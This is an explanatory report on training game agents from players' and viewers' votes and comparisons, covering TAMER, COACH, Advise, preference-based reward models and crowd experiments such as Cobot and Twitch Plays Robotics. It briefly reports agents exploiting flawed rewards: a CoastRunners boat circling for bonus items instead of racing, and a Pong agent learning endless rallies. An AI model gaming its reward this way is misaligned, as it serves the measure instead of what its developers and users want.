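# Training game AI on the judgements of crowds of players and viewers

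## What does it mean to train a game AI on players' judgements?

A game AI is a program that controls a character or a side in a video game, such as an opponent, a teammate or a pet. Training one on players' judgements means showing people what the program does, collecting their approval and disapproval, and adjusting the program to get more approval. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats the field as a framework for making a series of decisions when consequences are delayed and information is limited, which describes most games fairly well.

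The program that acts in the game is the agent. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and the rule is usually a matter of odds: here, spring with probability 0.2, spin with probability 0.3, and so on. After acting, the agent receives a reward, which is just a number, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the whole course of play. The quantity to raise is the expected value of

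$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The situation is the picture on the screen, the actions are the moves of the player's figure, and the reward is the game's own score. Nobody has to watch, because the game computes the score by itself.

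### Goals that no score captures

Much of what developers want from an agent has no such number. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a contest in Minecraft whose tasks included adding a house to a village in the style of its neighbours, without damaging the village. A programmer could write a check for walls, a door and a roof, but an agent trained on that check would learn to produce only those features, and the style would be left to chance. *BEDD* (2023), the paper on a later dataset from the same contest, points out that for tasks of this kind an agent needs human feedback or data even to identify what the task is.

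Shah and colleagues trace the difficulty to the reward function, which in training completely defines right behaviour in every situation that could arise, including those its author never thought about. This can go wrong even in a game that keeps score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to score points learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus items, and never finished the race.

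A program could test whether a humanoid figure jumps by measuring how far its feet leave the ground, but that test doesn't work for every body, and other commands would need tests of their own. Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017), in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, let viewers of a live stream type any command to simulated robots. One of the ten body types was a sphere with a pendulum inside it, which has no feet, and programmers can't write tests in advance for words that viewers have yet to make up. "Be good company" is even harder to test. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, wanted their chatting agent to say things that people in a text-based online world would find useful or amusing, and expected hand-written rules about when a remark is welcome to be inaccurate and soon out of date.

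Commercial developers have the same trouble with ordinary opponents. Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who built game agents at large studios, small studios and industrial laboratories. One designer named "Is it fun?" as the most important criterion. Two engineers thought it harder to build a good computer opponent for a novice than for an experienced player. This makes sense, because an opponent that wins every match is no use to a beginner, even though its score is perfect. An engineer who worked with reinforcement learning added that a better training graph did not necessarily mean a better experience for the player. These interviews are six years old, but *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) still calls reward design notoriously difficult.

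### Demonstration, control and judgement

If no program can compute the reward, the information has to come from people, and a crowd can supply it in more than one form. One form is a demonstration, a record of a human playing that the agent can imitate. Shah and colleagues offered contestants recordings that captured, twenty times a second, the picture on a player's screen and the player's key presses and mouse movements. An agent can learn from these recordings to predict what the person would do next, and then do it. Demonstrations require somebody who can perform the task, however, and nobody has practice at jumping with the body of a thirty-segment robot.

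A crowd can also control the game directly. In February 2014 an anonymous developer let viewers of the streaming site Twitch steer a single character in *Pokémon Red* by typing button names into the chat. Aleta and Moreno (2018) report in *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* that about a million people took part over 17 days. They chose the next button, even in the mode that put the choice to a vote, and no agent learned from their choices.

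A judgement, by contrast, is an opinion that somebody gives after watching what the agent did. The rest of this report is about judgements, which come in two main forms. Evaluative feedback, such as a yes/no vote, signals approval or disapproval of something the agent did. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two clips of behaviour is better.

Judgements are useful for training because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who is useful despite usually being unable to match the athlete. They also cite a 2018 experiment with Atari games in which agents that learned from people's feedback played better than the people who had trained them. However, they note that trainers may need to be skilled at giving feedback even when they don't need to be skilled at the game, so the experiment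 does not prove that any onlooker could do the job.

People find it easier to compare than to give absolute ratings, according to *CueLearner* (2025), though both can require many answers before the agent reliably learns what people want. Asking about a whole stretch of play reduces the number of answers needed because, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explains, nobody has to label every action. But a comparison takes longer to watch, and a verdict on a stretch of play doesn't show which moment led to it.

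### Who the judges are

Stream viewers typically see the agent briefly and from outside. Mahoor and colleagues showed each robot for thirty seconds and asked viewers to vote yes or no. A viewer can tell a jump from a failure to jump about as well as anyone, but has little idea what the robot can sense or how the vote will affect it. Viewers are also there to be entertained. The researchers kept adding new robots to the stream because people who see novel behaviour are more likely to stay, and they displayed a leaderboard on which every command or vote earned a point, whether or not the vote was right.

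Players inside the game have to deal with the agent's behavior, and they want an agent that suits them. They know who else is in the room and what happened a minute ago, so they can judge whether a remark or a rescue was welcome at that moment. But they are also busy playing, and Isbell and colleagues found that users varied greatly in how well they understood the effect of their rewards and punishments.

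A paid rater is someone the developer pays to judge, who need not be playing the game. In the procedure that Shah and colleagues proposed, raters read a description of the task, look at examples that show how good particular attempts were, and then say which of two videos shows the better performance. They therefore know exactly what the developer asked for, but they can't tell from two videos whether the agent would still be good company after an evening of play. Aleta and Moreno also point to experiments in which payment weakened people's own motivation or led them to attend only to what their employer measured.

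The main reason to use the judgements of players and viewers is that designers have limited time, while players and viewers are numerous and already watching. One engineer in the study by Jacob and colleagues described a game that produced five samples of play per second for an agent that needed a couple of million, so it had to run for weeks before the agent learned anything. No designer can sit through that, change the settings and sit through it again. Small studios often had no testers and did the testing themselves. Large studios had testers, but a designer at one warned that they might report unusual but desirable behaviour as a bug.

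### Once round the loop

Suppose a developer wants a pet in an online game to jump when a player says "jump". A player says the word. The pet's policy gives jumping a probability of 0.2, and this time the pet jumps. Of the ten players nearby, seven press "yes" and three press "no".

The presses arrive a second or two later, when the pet may already be spinning on the spot. The developer needs a rule for deciding which action each piece of feedback was about, a problem known as credit assignment. Isbell and colleagues credited all feedback that arrived before the agent's next self-initiated action to the current one, which is reasonable for an agent that takes such actions only every few minutes. Mahoor and colleagues had voters type the first letter of the robot's colour.

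Next comes aggregation, which means combining several people's judgements of one item into a single label. A simple way is to subtract the noes from the yeses and divide by the number of votes:

$$\frac{7 - 3}{7 + 3} = 0.4$$

The result ranges from −1, if everybody disapproves, to +1, if everybody approves. Mahoor and colleagues used this formula when they trained a model to predict how the crowd would vote. A model that predicts human judgements is called a reward model when its predictions are used as the agent's reward. A reward model is useful because people tire long before the agent has practised enough, and the model can keep scoring attempts that no human sees.

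Because the label of 0.4 is positive, the training update raises the probability that the pet springs when it receives the word "jump", perhaps from 0.2 to 0.25. The pet then returns to the players, who judge it again.

This last step matters because the changed pet will get into situations that the old one never reached, and players may dislike what they see there. *Assessing Policy Updates* notes that human feedback can itself introduce unwanted behaviour, and that a handful of clips is a poor summary of a policy, so people may struggle to tell whether the agent they have just corrected is any better. Professionals struggle with this too. One engineer whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed found that adjusting an agent's settings did not immediately produce a visible difference.

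### Why the votes differ from what they should be

Seven yeses and three noes could mean several things, and what the developer ought to do about them depends on which is true.

The player may have meant one of the noes for the spin and pressed late. Random error of this kind is called noise, and it tends to cancel when many judgements are combined. Mahoor and colleagues faced a version of it, because network delay could assign a viewer's vote to the robot after the one they had watched. The stream picked each robot at random, so the stray votes did not consistently favour or harm any particular robot. Collecting more votes, or more reliable ones, reduces the effect of noise.

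The yes answers may be wrong too. Perhaps the pet only stretched its legs, and from where the players stood it seemed to leave the ground. An error that many judges share in the same direction is called bias, and adding more judges does not cancel it. A thousand players at the same angle would be as wrong as seven, and the developer would be much more confident in the result. Shah and colleagues expected a similar problem with their raters, who might overlook what matters or give weight to features that hardly matter. This did not concern them much, since contestants were supposed to aim at the raters' verdict. It is a bigger problem for a studio that uses raters as a stand-in for its players. To address bias, the developer has to change what the judges see or what they are asked, or correct their answers using an outside standard.

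One of the players who pressed "no" may also have seen everything correctly and simply not want a pet that leaps about whenever somebody says "jump" in conversation. Averaging handles such differences in taste badly. If half the players want a lively pet and half want a calm one, a pet that is lively half the time may please nobody. Isbell and colleagues had their agent learn separately from each user and blend the results according to who was present. Without such an approach, the developer has to decide whose taste prevails. Learning from feedback does not settle that question. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the method can match a particular person's view, while other people may reasonably hold a different one.

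The vote count alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people again helps somewhat, because people usually repeat votes that reflect their tastes and rarely repeat accidental ones. But Isbell and colleagues found that users' preferences drifted as they grew bored with the agent, so someone who answers differently the second time may have changed their mind rather than made a mistake.

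### When there is no expert to ask

Bias is the hardest of these to detect from the crowd's answers alone, and developers usually check for it with expert labels. An expert label is the judgement of someone with proven skill at the task, and it serves as the standard of correctness. With enough expert labels, a developer can estimate a judge's reliability, which is the probability that the judge's answer is correct. The developer can also include gold questions, which have known answers, to test whether a judge is paying attention. These methods work well for questions such as whether a move in a strategy game was sound, or whether the pet's feet left the ground.

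It is unclear who the expert on "fun" would be. Designers, unlike players, know what they intended, which is why one person interviewed by Jacob and colleagues thought that nothing could replace playtesting by designers. But players may be the best available authority on whether they enjoy the game. "Believable" is a little easier to judge, since a developer can compare the agent's actions with what a person would do, as one interviewee did. Another warned that agents which imitate people without restraint can turn toxic, so an agent could pass that comparison and still be unwelcome.

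No expert's judgement outranks the players', so a developer can check only whether each player judges consistently and whether players agree with one another. Players who all share a bias would pass both checks.

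## How is a vote turned into a change in the agent's behaviour?

When a pet's jump gets seven yeses and three noes, developers have to turn those votes into a change in the numbers that make up the pet's policy. They can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in what a "yes" means. One method may treat it as an amount of approval to predict, and another as a judgement of whether the pet is improving. The choice of method matters most when the vote is wrong, because with some methods the effect of the mistake fades after a few more votes, while with others the agent keeps training on it for hours.

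### Predicting the trainer's approval

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, treats approval as a quantity to predict. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave the agent a model of its trainer, written $\hat H(s,a)$, which estimates how much approval the trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent simply takes the action with the highest estimate. When the trainer presses a button, worth $h = +1$ for yes or $h = -1$ for no, the program moves the estimate a little way towards the press. In the simplest case, with one stored number for each action in each situation, the change is

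$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,[h - \hat H(s,a)]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Knox and Stone suggest a step size of 0.01 or less, so one press closes at most a hundredth of the gap.

The agent does not change its behaviour when the trainer gives no vote, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied. It also does not add up approval over future steps, whereas an agent that learns from a game's score must add up future points. Knox and Stone argue that a person who approves of a move has already considered where it leads, so the vote is a direct label on that move.

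Knox and Stone tried this on Tetris and on Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill as quickly as possible. The agents learned to play well in fewer games than established algorithms that had no trainer. But the trainers had more preparation than a stream viewer gets. According to their published instructions, people who trained the Tetris agent practised for about ten minutes beforehand, and people who trained the car first drove it themselves until they knew what a near-perfect run looked like.

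A falling Tetris piece leaves time for a verdict on the piece before it. A pet that acts four times a second does not, so the program has to share each press among several recent actions. It does this with a curve $f(x)$ for human reaction time, which describes how likely a press is to refer to something that happened $x$ seconds earlier. An action that occupied the stretch from $a$ to $b$ seconds before the press receives the share

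$$\int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

which is the form that *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) gives for TAMER's credit assignment. In the terms of *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the share is the credit that one press gives to one time step.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) ran TAMER with a flat credit curve between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press. For a pet that acts every quarter of a second, a press then gives 8% of its credit to the latest action, 42% to each of the two before it and 8% to the one before those. If the pet jumped and had just begun to spin when the "yes" arrived, the jump gets five times as much credit as the spin. Half of the credit still goes to whatever the pet did before jumping, but those actions vary over many presses while the jump is always there, so the jump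 gains the most.

*Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the original TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network. It compared crediting feedback equally to all actions taken 0.28 to 4 seconds earlier with giving more weight to recent actions. On the Atari game Bowling, its agents outscored their own trainers after seven minutes of training and an expert player after fifteen. The original TAMER failed to learn a useful policy in the time allowed.

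Under TAMER, a single wrong vote can change what the pet does, but later votes can correct it. Suppose yes counts as 1 and no as −1, and the estimate is 0.40 for jumping and 0.39 for spinning. With a step size of 0.01, a mistaken "no" lowers the estimate for jumping to 0.386, so the pet spins at the next command. If players disapprove of the spin, its estimate falls too and the pet goes back to jumping. Over many votes, the estimate settles near their average, which is 0.4 if seven in ten are yeses. Averaging doesn't remove consistent mistakes, though. If players regularly mistake a stretch for a jump, the pet will learn to stretch.

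### Praise that means "better than before"

A correct vote can also make an agent behave worse. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER and many rapid rewards to train a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so the program lowered its estimate of the reward for staying below its estimate for moving forward.

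They designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) so that praise always makes an action more likely. It builds on their finding that trainers grade an action against how the learner has been behaving, so that "yes" means roughly "better than usual". Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose.

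Suppose a jump is worth 10, a hop 6 and lying still 0. While the pet nearly always lies still, $V$ is close to 0 and a hop has an advantage of about +6, so players cheer it. Once the pet nearly always jumps, $V$ is close to 10 and a hop has an advantage of about −4. By then the jump's advantage has shrunk to almost nothing, which fits the way people stop praising a trick an animal has mastered.

COACH puts the feedback $f$ straight into the policy, with no model of the trainer in between:

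$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

$\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the policy, and $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change them to make the action more likely. Dividing by the action's probability gives rare actions larger updates, which makes up for people having fewer chances to judge them.

Suppose a pet has five equally likely actions, including jumping, and a score for each. Its policy turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one "yes" raises the probability of jumping from 0.2 to 0.216. A mistaken "no" would instead lower it from 0.2 to 0.184, and a later "yes" would bring it back to about 0.2.

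COACH applies each press to what the agent did a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for reaction time. It also keeps a fading record of older decisions, called an eligibility trace, so that praise reinforces those too. In the robot experiment, the trace for ordinary presses lost half its strength in about half a second. The trace for a special +4 reward took nearly four minutes to fade by half, which is longer than the researchers spent training any one behaviour. A mistaken +4 would therefore reinforce nearly everything the robot had done in the session, so it would be unwise to give a crowd that button.

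The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler skills. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew exactly what kind of feedback COACH needed. The proof that COACH reaches a locally best policy also assumes feedback that matches $Q$ or the advantage. Both depend on the agent's current policy, which a trainer can only guess at by watching. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three ways trainers might give feedback and found that COACH can behave sub-optimally. They proved that a modified version converges under all three.

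A crowd makes the baseline even harder to determine. A viewer who has watched for an hour may boo a hop that a newcomer cheers, though both are grading in the way COACH relies on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw pixels, but it too used a single human trainer.

### Votes as evidence

If a vote is evidence about which action is right, the developer needs to know how strong the evidence is. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, made this the basis of a rule called Advise, which they published in 2013. They assume that each vote is correct with probability $C$, the trainer's reliability. If $d$ is the number of yeses minus the number of noes for an action, the probability that the action is right is

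$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A "yes" is $C/(1-C)$ times as likely if the jump was right as if it was wrong, and each "no" cancels one "yes". If the odds that the jump was right start out even, $d$ more "yes" votes than "no" votes raise them to $(C/(1-C))^d$ to 1.

With $C = 0.7$ and $d = 3$, this gives a probability of $0.343/(0.343 + 0.027)$, or 0.93. With $C = 0.6$, the same surplus of three yes votes gives only 0.77. With $C = 0.5$, the probability stays at 0.5 however many people vote, because votes that are right only half the time carry no information.

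A wrong vote changes the probability noticeably, but a few correct votes can reverse the effect. If one voter presses "no" by mistake instead of "yes", $d$ falls from 3 to 1 and, for $C = 0.7$, the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.70. Two more correct "yes" votes restore it.

The larger risk is a wrong value of $C$. At $C = 0.7$, seven yeses against three noes give $d = 4$ and a probability of 0.97, and 70 yeses against 66 noes give the same result. A crowd that splits 70 to 66 is very unlikely to be right 70% of the time, but a developer who fixed $C$ in advance would still get 0.97. The formula also treats votes as independent, so it counts a mistake that seven players share as seven separate pieces of evidence.

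Advise was meant to work alongside a game's own score. The agent multiplies the probabilities from the votes by those it has learned from the score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, an agent might have learned from the score to jump with probability 0.4 and spin with probability 0.6. If jumping then gets three more yes votes than no votes, its probability rises to 0.89 at $C = 0.7$ and to 0.69 at $C = 0.6$.

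Griffith and colleagues tested the rule, called Advise, on small versions of Pac-Man (5 by 5 squares) and Frogger (4 by 4 squares). The trainer was a program that consulted a handmade table of correct moves and gave wrong answers at a set rate. When it was right 55% of the time, three rival methods that turn votes into reward points blocked learning in several cases, while Advise stayed near or above the level of an agent without feedback. When the trainer commented on half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise did best in Frogger, but one of the rivals beat it in Pac-Man.

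They also gave Advise wrong estimates of $C$. When the true reliability was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the votes nearly useless. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, though they warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. They left reaction time for later work, so every simulated vote was credited to the action it judged, whereas some real votes would be credited to the wrong one. A real crowd also has no single $C$, which is why later versions of Advise estimate one for each trainer.

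### From comparisons to a reward model

With pairwise comparisons, players no longer need a standard for what deserves a "yes". From many such judgements a developer can train a reward model that gives a number to each moment of play. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the totals of these numbers over two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons, then gives the probability that a judge prefers the first clip:

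$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the totals. It is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 88% when the gap is 2. Chess ratings use the same principle to forecast who will win from the difference between two players' points.

Training adjusts the reward model so that its forecasts fit the answers. It does so by reducing the cross-entropy loss, summed over all pairs that people have judged:

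$$-\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

If the judge chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. For a tie, both are one half.

If the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge will prefer the first of two clips, and the judge does, the loss is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap between the clips' scores. If the judge prefers the second clip, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by nearly three times as much. This larger correction helps when the model was wrong, but it makes the model worse if the judge pressed the wrong key.

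Over many pairs, the model gradually assigns higher numbers to moments that keep appearing in preferred clips, which is how it learns which moments to credit for the votes. This requires variety in the clips. If the pet barks every time it jumps, no number of comparisons will separate the effect of the bark from that of the jump.

### Seven Atari games without a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train agents on seven Atari games. They withheld the score from the agent and blacked out the part of the screen that showed it. While the agent practised with the reward model's output as its reward, the system picked pairs of clips from that practice for people to compare and kept training the reward model on their answers.

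The judges were paid raters who received a short description of each game and were told to play it for five minutes. They then watched pairs of 1.7-second clips and chose the one in which "better things happen". They could also declare a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the system discarded the pair. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The raters made 5,500 comparisons for each game, which took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, by the paper's estimate. The computing for one game cost about $25.

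Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on synthetic labels, which came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. With 3,300 of these labels, agents on BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to agents trained on the true score itself. On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on synthetic labels improved a great deal but never did that well, even though every label was correct.

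Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller, in which case 5,500 labels from paid raters would be about as useful as roughly 3,300 synthetic ones. The authors suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between raters, and the uneven pace of labelling are possible causes, the last because it could concentrate labels on narrow parts of the game. They did not separate the effects of the three.

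In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The authors think that short clips of this game may be hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the real score. An agent scores only by overtaking, which it rarely manages by chance, but the raters tended to favour any progress towards the next car. Each result from human labels comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three, so small differences between them mean little.

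The system also allowed for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, which kept its forecast for any pair between 5% and 95%. This matters most when one clip is obviously better. If the gap between two clips is 5, the plain formula gives the worse clip a 0.7% chance of being chosen, so a mistaken vote for it has a large effect on the model. With the allowance, the same vote has about a ninth of that effect.

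The allowance for mistakes was about right. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up, measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among its human judges. Adding errors at those rates to synthetic labels had little effect on performance in most games, but significantly reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

Random errors mostly shrink the gaps between clips' scores without changing their order. If judges pick the worse of two clips one time in ten, the plain formula fits a gap of about 2.2, with the better clip still ahead. An error that judges share can reverse the order, and the agent then trains on the reversed order for millions of steps that no human sees. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem even with error-free synthetic labels when they collected all the labels at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true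 goal, and in Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced endless rallies. Developers therefore have to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changes.

The method also worked where no score existed. The researchers answered about 1,300 comparisons themselves to train an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars, and the agent did so for a substantial fraction of each game. Of their Atari results, this is the closest to training a pet to behave in a certain way, though the judges had set the goal themselves.

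### Votes that only steer exploration

Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) uses votes only to suggest where the agent should explore next. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* for tasks with a known end state, such as a kitchen with the microwave door open. People compare two states that the agent has already reached and pick the one closer to the goal. A Bradley–Terry model turns their answers into an estimated distance $D$ from each state to the goal. The agent then chooses a state it has already reached, with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha D}$, returns to it and explores from there by acting at random for a while. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the agent favours states with a low $D$.

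The policy itself learns from records of the agent's own attempts, without using the votes, through a technique called hindsight relabelling. Each record is a correct example of how to reach the place where the attempt ended, so the agent can learn from it as if that place had been the goal.

Suppose the agent has reached two rooms, at estimated distances of 1 and 2, and $\alpha$ is 1. It returns to the nearer room 73% of the time. If bad votes swap the two estimates, it returns there only 27% of the time and goes to the wrong room otherwise. That wastes time, but the agent still learns correctly how to reach the wrong room. Torne and colleagues checked this in a simulated building with four rooms by adding random errors to synthetic answers. The agent learned more slowly with more error but still found the goal.

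The researchers also tested the method with a real crowd of 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, recruited from the acquaintances of the collaborators. Each volunteer compared pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding door, a microwave and a cabinet in turn. Most needed only a couple of minutes. Their 2,678 answers trained the robot better than synthetic answers did, probably because the rule behind the synthetic answers was crude. They also trained it better than 1,670 answers from four people. The researchers take this as a sign that a wider variety of judges does no harm, but the crowd also gave 60% more answers, so it is unclear whether variety helped. The results may also not carry over to a stream audience, because these volunteers had no reason to send the robot the wrong way.

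In tests with synthetic answers, HuGE also beat a reward model in the style of Christiano and colleagues. On a block-stacking task, its average final distance from the goal was 0.0, against 6.5 for the reward model. The task was difficult because the solution was hard to find, and HuGE helps with that search. An ordinary learning algorithm that received the distance-based reward directly, with no votes, finished at 6.6, so the gap should not be credited to HuGE's tolerance of bad votes.

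HuGE can protect the agent from bad votes only when the developer can specify the goal without the crowd. For the jump, the developer could use a picture of the pet in mid-air, but no picture can show that a pet is good company. For that kind of goal, the votes have to shape the reward or the policy, so mistakes in them affect the agent's behaviour.

### Which methods are still in use

Reward models are still used for agents of this kind. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trains them on comparisons and several other forms of feedback, though its judges are simulated. *CueLearner* (2025) uses feedback to guide exploration, but people give hints about how to improve an action instead of choosing between states. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used TAMER, with its credit assignment unchanged, on a small task in which an agent had to collect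 a nut.

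## What happened when crowds trained agents in live games and streams?

The researchers who designed TAMER and COACH worked with one trainer at a time, who had come specifically to train the agent. In a public game or stream, people come and go as they please. Four research groups had many players or viewers train learning agents, in work published between 2001 and 2022. Their agents were far less capable than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a new system could learn. How people gave feedback, or stopped giving it, is probably a better guide to what a developer would face now.

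### An agent with 254 trainers

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world founded in 1990. Its users move between rooms, talk, and act by typing verbs such as "comfort". From May to October 2000, an agent called Cobot learned there from users' feedback. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held five to twenty people.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, change the subject in one of four ways, or start a roll call in one of two ways. A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game in which somebody announces a feeling, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who shares it joins in.

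Any user could type "reward" or "punish" to send Cobot a positive or negative number. Isbell and colleagues also counted verbs that people already used on one another, such as "hug" for approval and "spank" for disapproval. They gave these verbs less weight, which makes sense because people sometimes used them playfully. Cobot also chatted and answered questions when users spoke to it, and users who rewarded those replies were unknowingly rewarding whichever of the nine actions it had taken last.

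Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and blended the policies according to who was present. Each policy could take account of circumstances, such as how busy the room was and how many of the user's friends were there. Isbell and colleagues chose separate policies partly because users had different tastes. They also needed Cobot to learn quickly from little data, since users who saw no effect would lose interest. Finally, they expected a few people to do most of the training and did not want those people to decide how Cobot treated everyone else.

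A few users gave much of Cobot's feedback. Cobot took 63,123 actions in five months and received 3,171 feedback events from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of those users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. One person, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

User M loved roll calls. The policy that Cobot learned for M chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for an agent choosing at random among the nine actions. If M is in the room with four people who have no clear preference, and Cobot takes a plain average of the five policies, it starts a roll call 38% of the time. M therefore noticeably influences Cobot without controlling its behaviour.

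For most users, however, the learned policy stayed close to random choice. They had given too little feedback to reveal a preference, and some may not have had a consistent one.

### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell, although researchers normally take a rising average as a sign that an agent is learning. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users may have grown bored with what they had enjoyed at first. They also suggest that users who were satisfied with Cobot's behaviour may have stopped giving feedback because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

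A satisfied user may reward Cobot less often, so its average reward can fall even while its behaviour improves. For example, suppose a user likes only roll calls and rewards half of them with +1. If Cobot starts a roll call in one of every five actions, its average reward is 0.1 per action. If it later starts one in almost every action but the user rewards only one in twenty, the average falls to about 0.05, even though Cobot is doing what the user wants about five times as often.

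The logs support this explanation for User M and for User S, another keen trainer, who gave feedback 69 times. Both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, although Cobot had learned their preferences. Total feedback also fell when the researchers counted punishments as positive amounts, so users were not simply replacing rewards with punishments. For everyone else, it is hard to tell satisfaction from boredom, because satisfied and bored users both stop giving feedback.

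Isbell and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of learning. They ranked actions by how much M had rewarded them, how likely M's policy was to choose them, and how often Cobot took them while M was in the room. The rankings agreed almost perfectly. They found a similar match for S, whose policy chose comments on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for random choice. Some policies also depended on circumstances. For example, one user seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had already been several.

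This is good evidence that a committed person can teach an agent their tastes in a room full of other people, but it doesn't show whether the group as a whole came to like Cobot better. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no second LambdaMOO in which to repeat the experiment.

### Matching votes to robots on a delayed stream

Cobot's users saw its actions almost as they happened, but video streams reach viewers with a delay, which makes it harder to tell what they are voting on. *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) describes how Twitch Plays Robotics, a Twitch stream of simulated robots, dealt with this delay. The stream's first run began in October 2015 and lasted 22 days, until few people were still watching.

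Viewers chose a new command every three minutes. In that time, the stream showed six robots for 30 seconds each, and viewers voted on them.

The video reached viewers 10 to 20 seconds late. A viewer who was 15 seconds behind and voted at a random moment while watching a robot had an even chance of voting after the next robot had started on the researchers' computer. The researchers couldn't subtract a fixed delay because the delay differed from viewer to viewer.

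Instead, they coloured the robots blue, orange and violet in rotation and had viewers tag each vote with the colour, so "by" meant yes to the blue robot. The program accepted votes for the current robot and the one before it, so a viewer who was 20 seconds behind still had ten seconds to vote after a robot left their screen. Blue robots started 90 seconds apart, so there was little risk of confusing one with the next.

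The crowd of 424 people cast 7,503 votes. Only 6,388 of the 57,108 robot evaluations, as the researchers call the 30-second showings, received a vote, and those averaged 1.18 votes each. The researchers turned each evaluation's votes into a score from −1 to +1, using the same formula that gave the pet's jump 0.4.

The averages imply that at least four in five of the judged evaluations had exactly one vote, so random errors had little chance to cancel out.

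### Predicting the crowd's answer to "jump"

The votes in this first run had no effect on how the robots moved. Each new robot got new random settings for the size, speed and timing of each joint's back-and-forth swing. After the stream had ended, Anetsberger and Bongard tested whether a model could learn to predict the votes from a robot's movements. Such a model could later serve as a reward model.

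They used the votes for "jump", which the crowd had chosen 385 times, compared with 58 for the next most popular command, "walk forward". This gave them 1,712 usable evaluations, divided between a robot with three body segments and one with seven. They had not recorded what the robots sensed during the stream, but they had saved the settings that determined each robot's movements, so they ran every robot again with touch sensors that recorded which segments were on the ground at each moment. A small neural network then learned to predict the vote score from these recordings.

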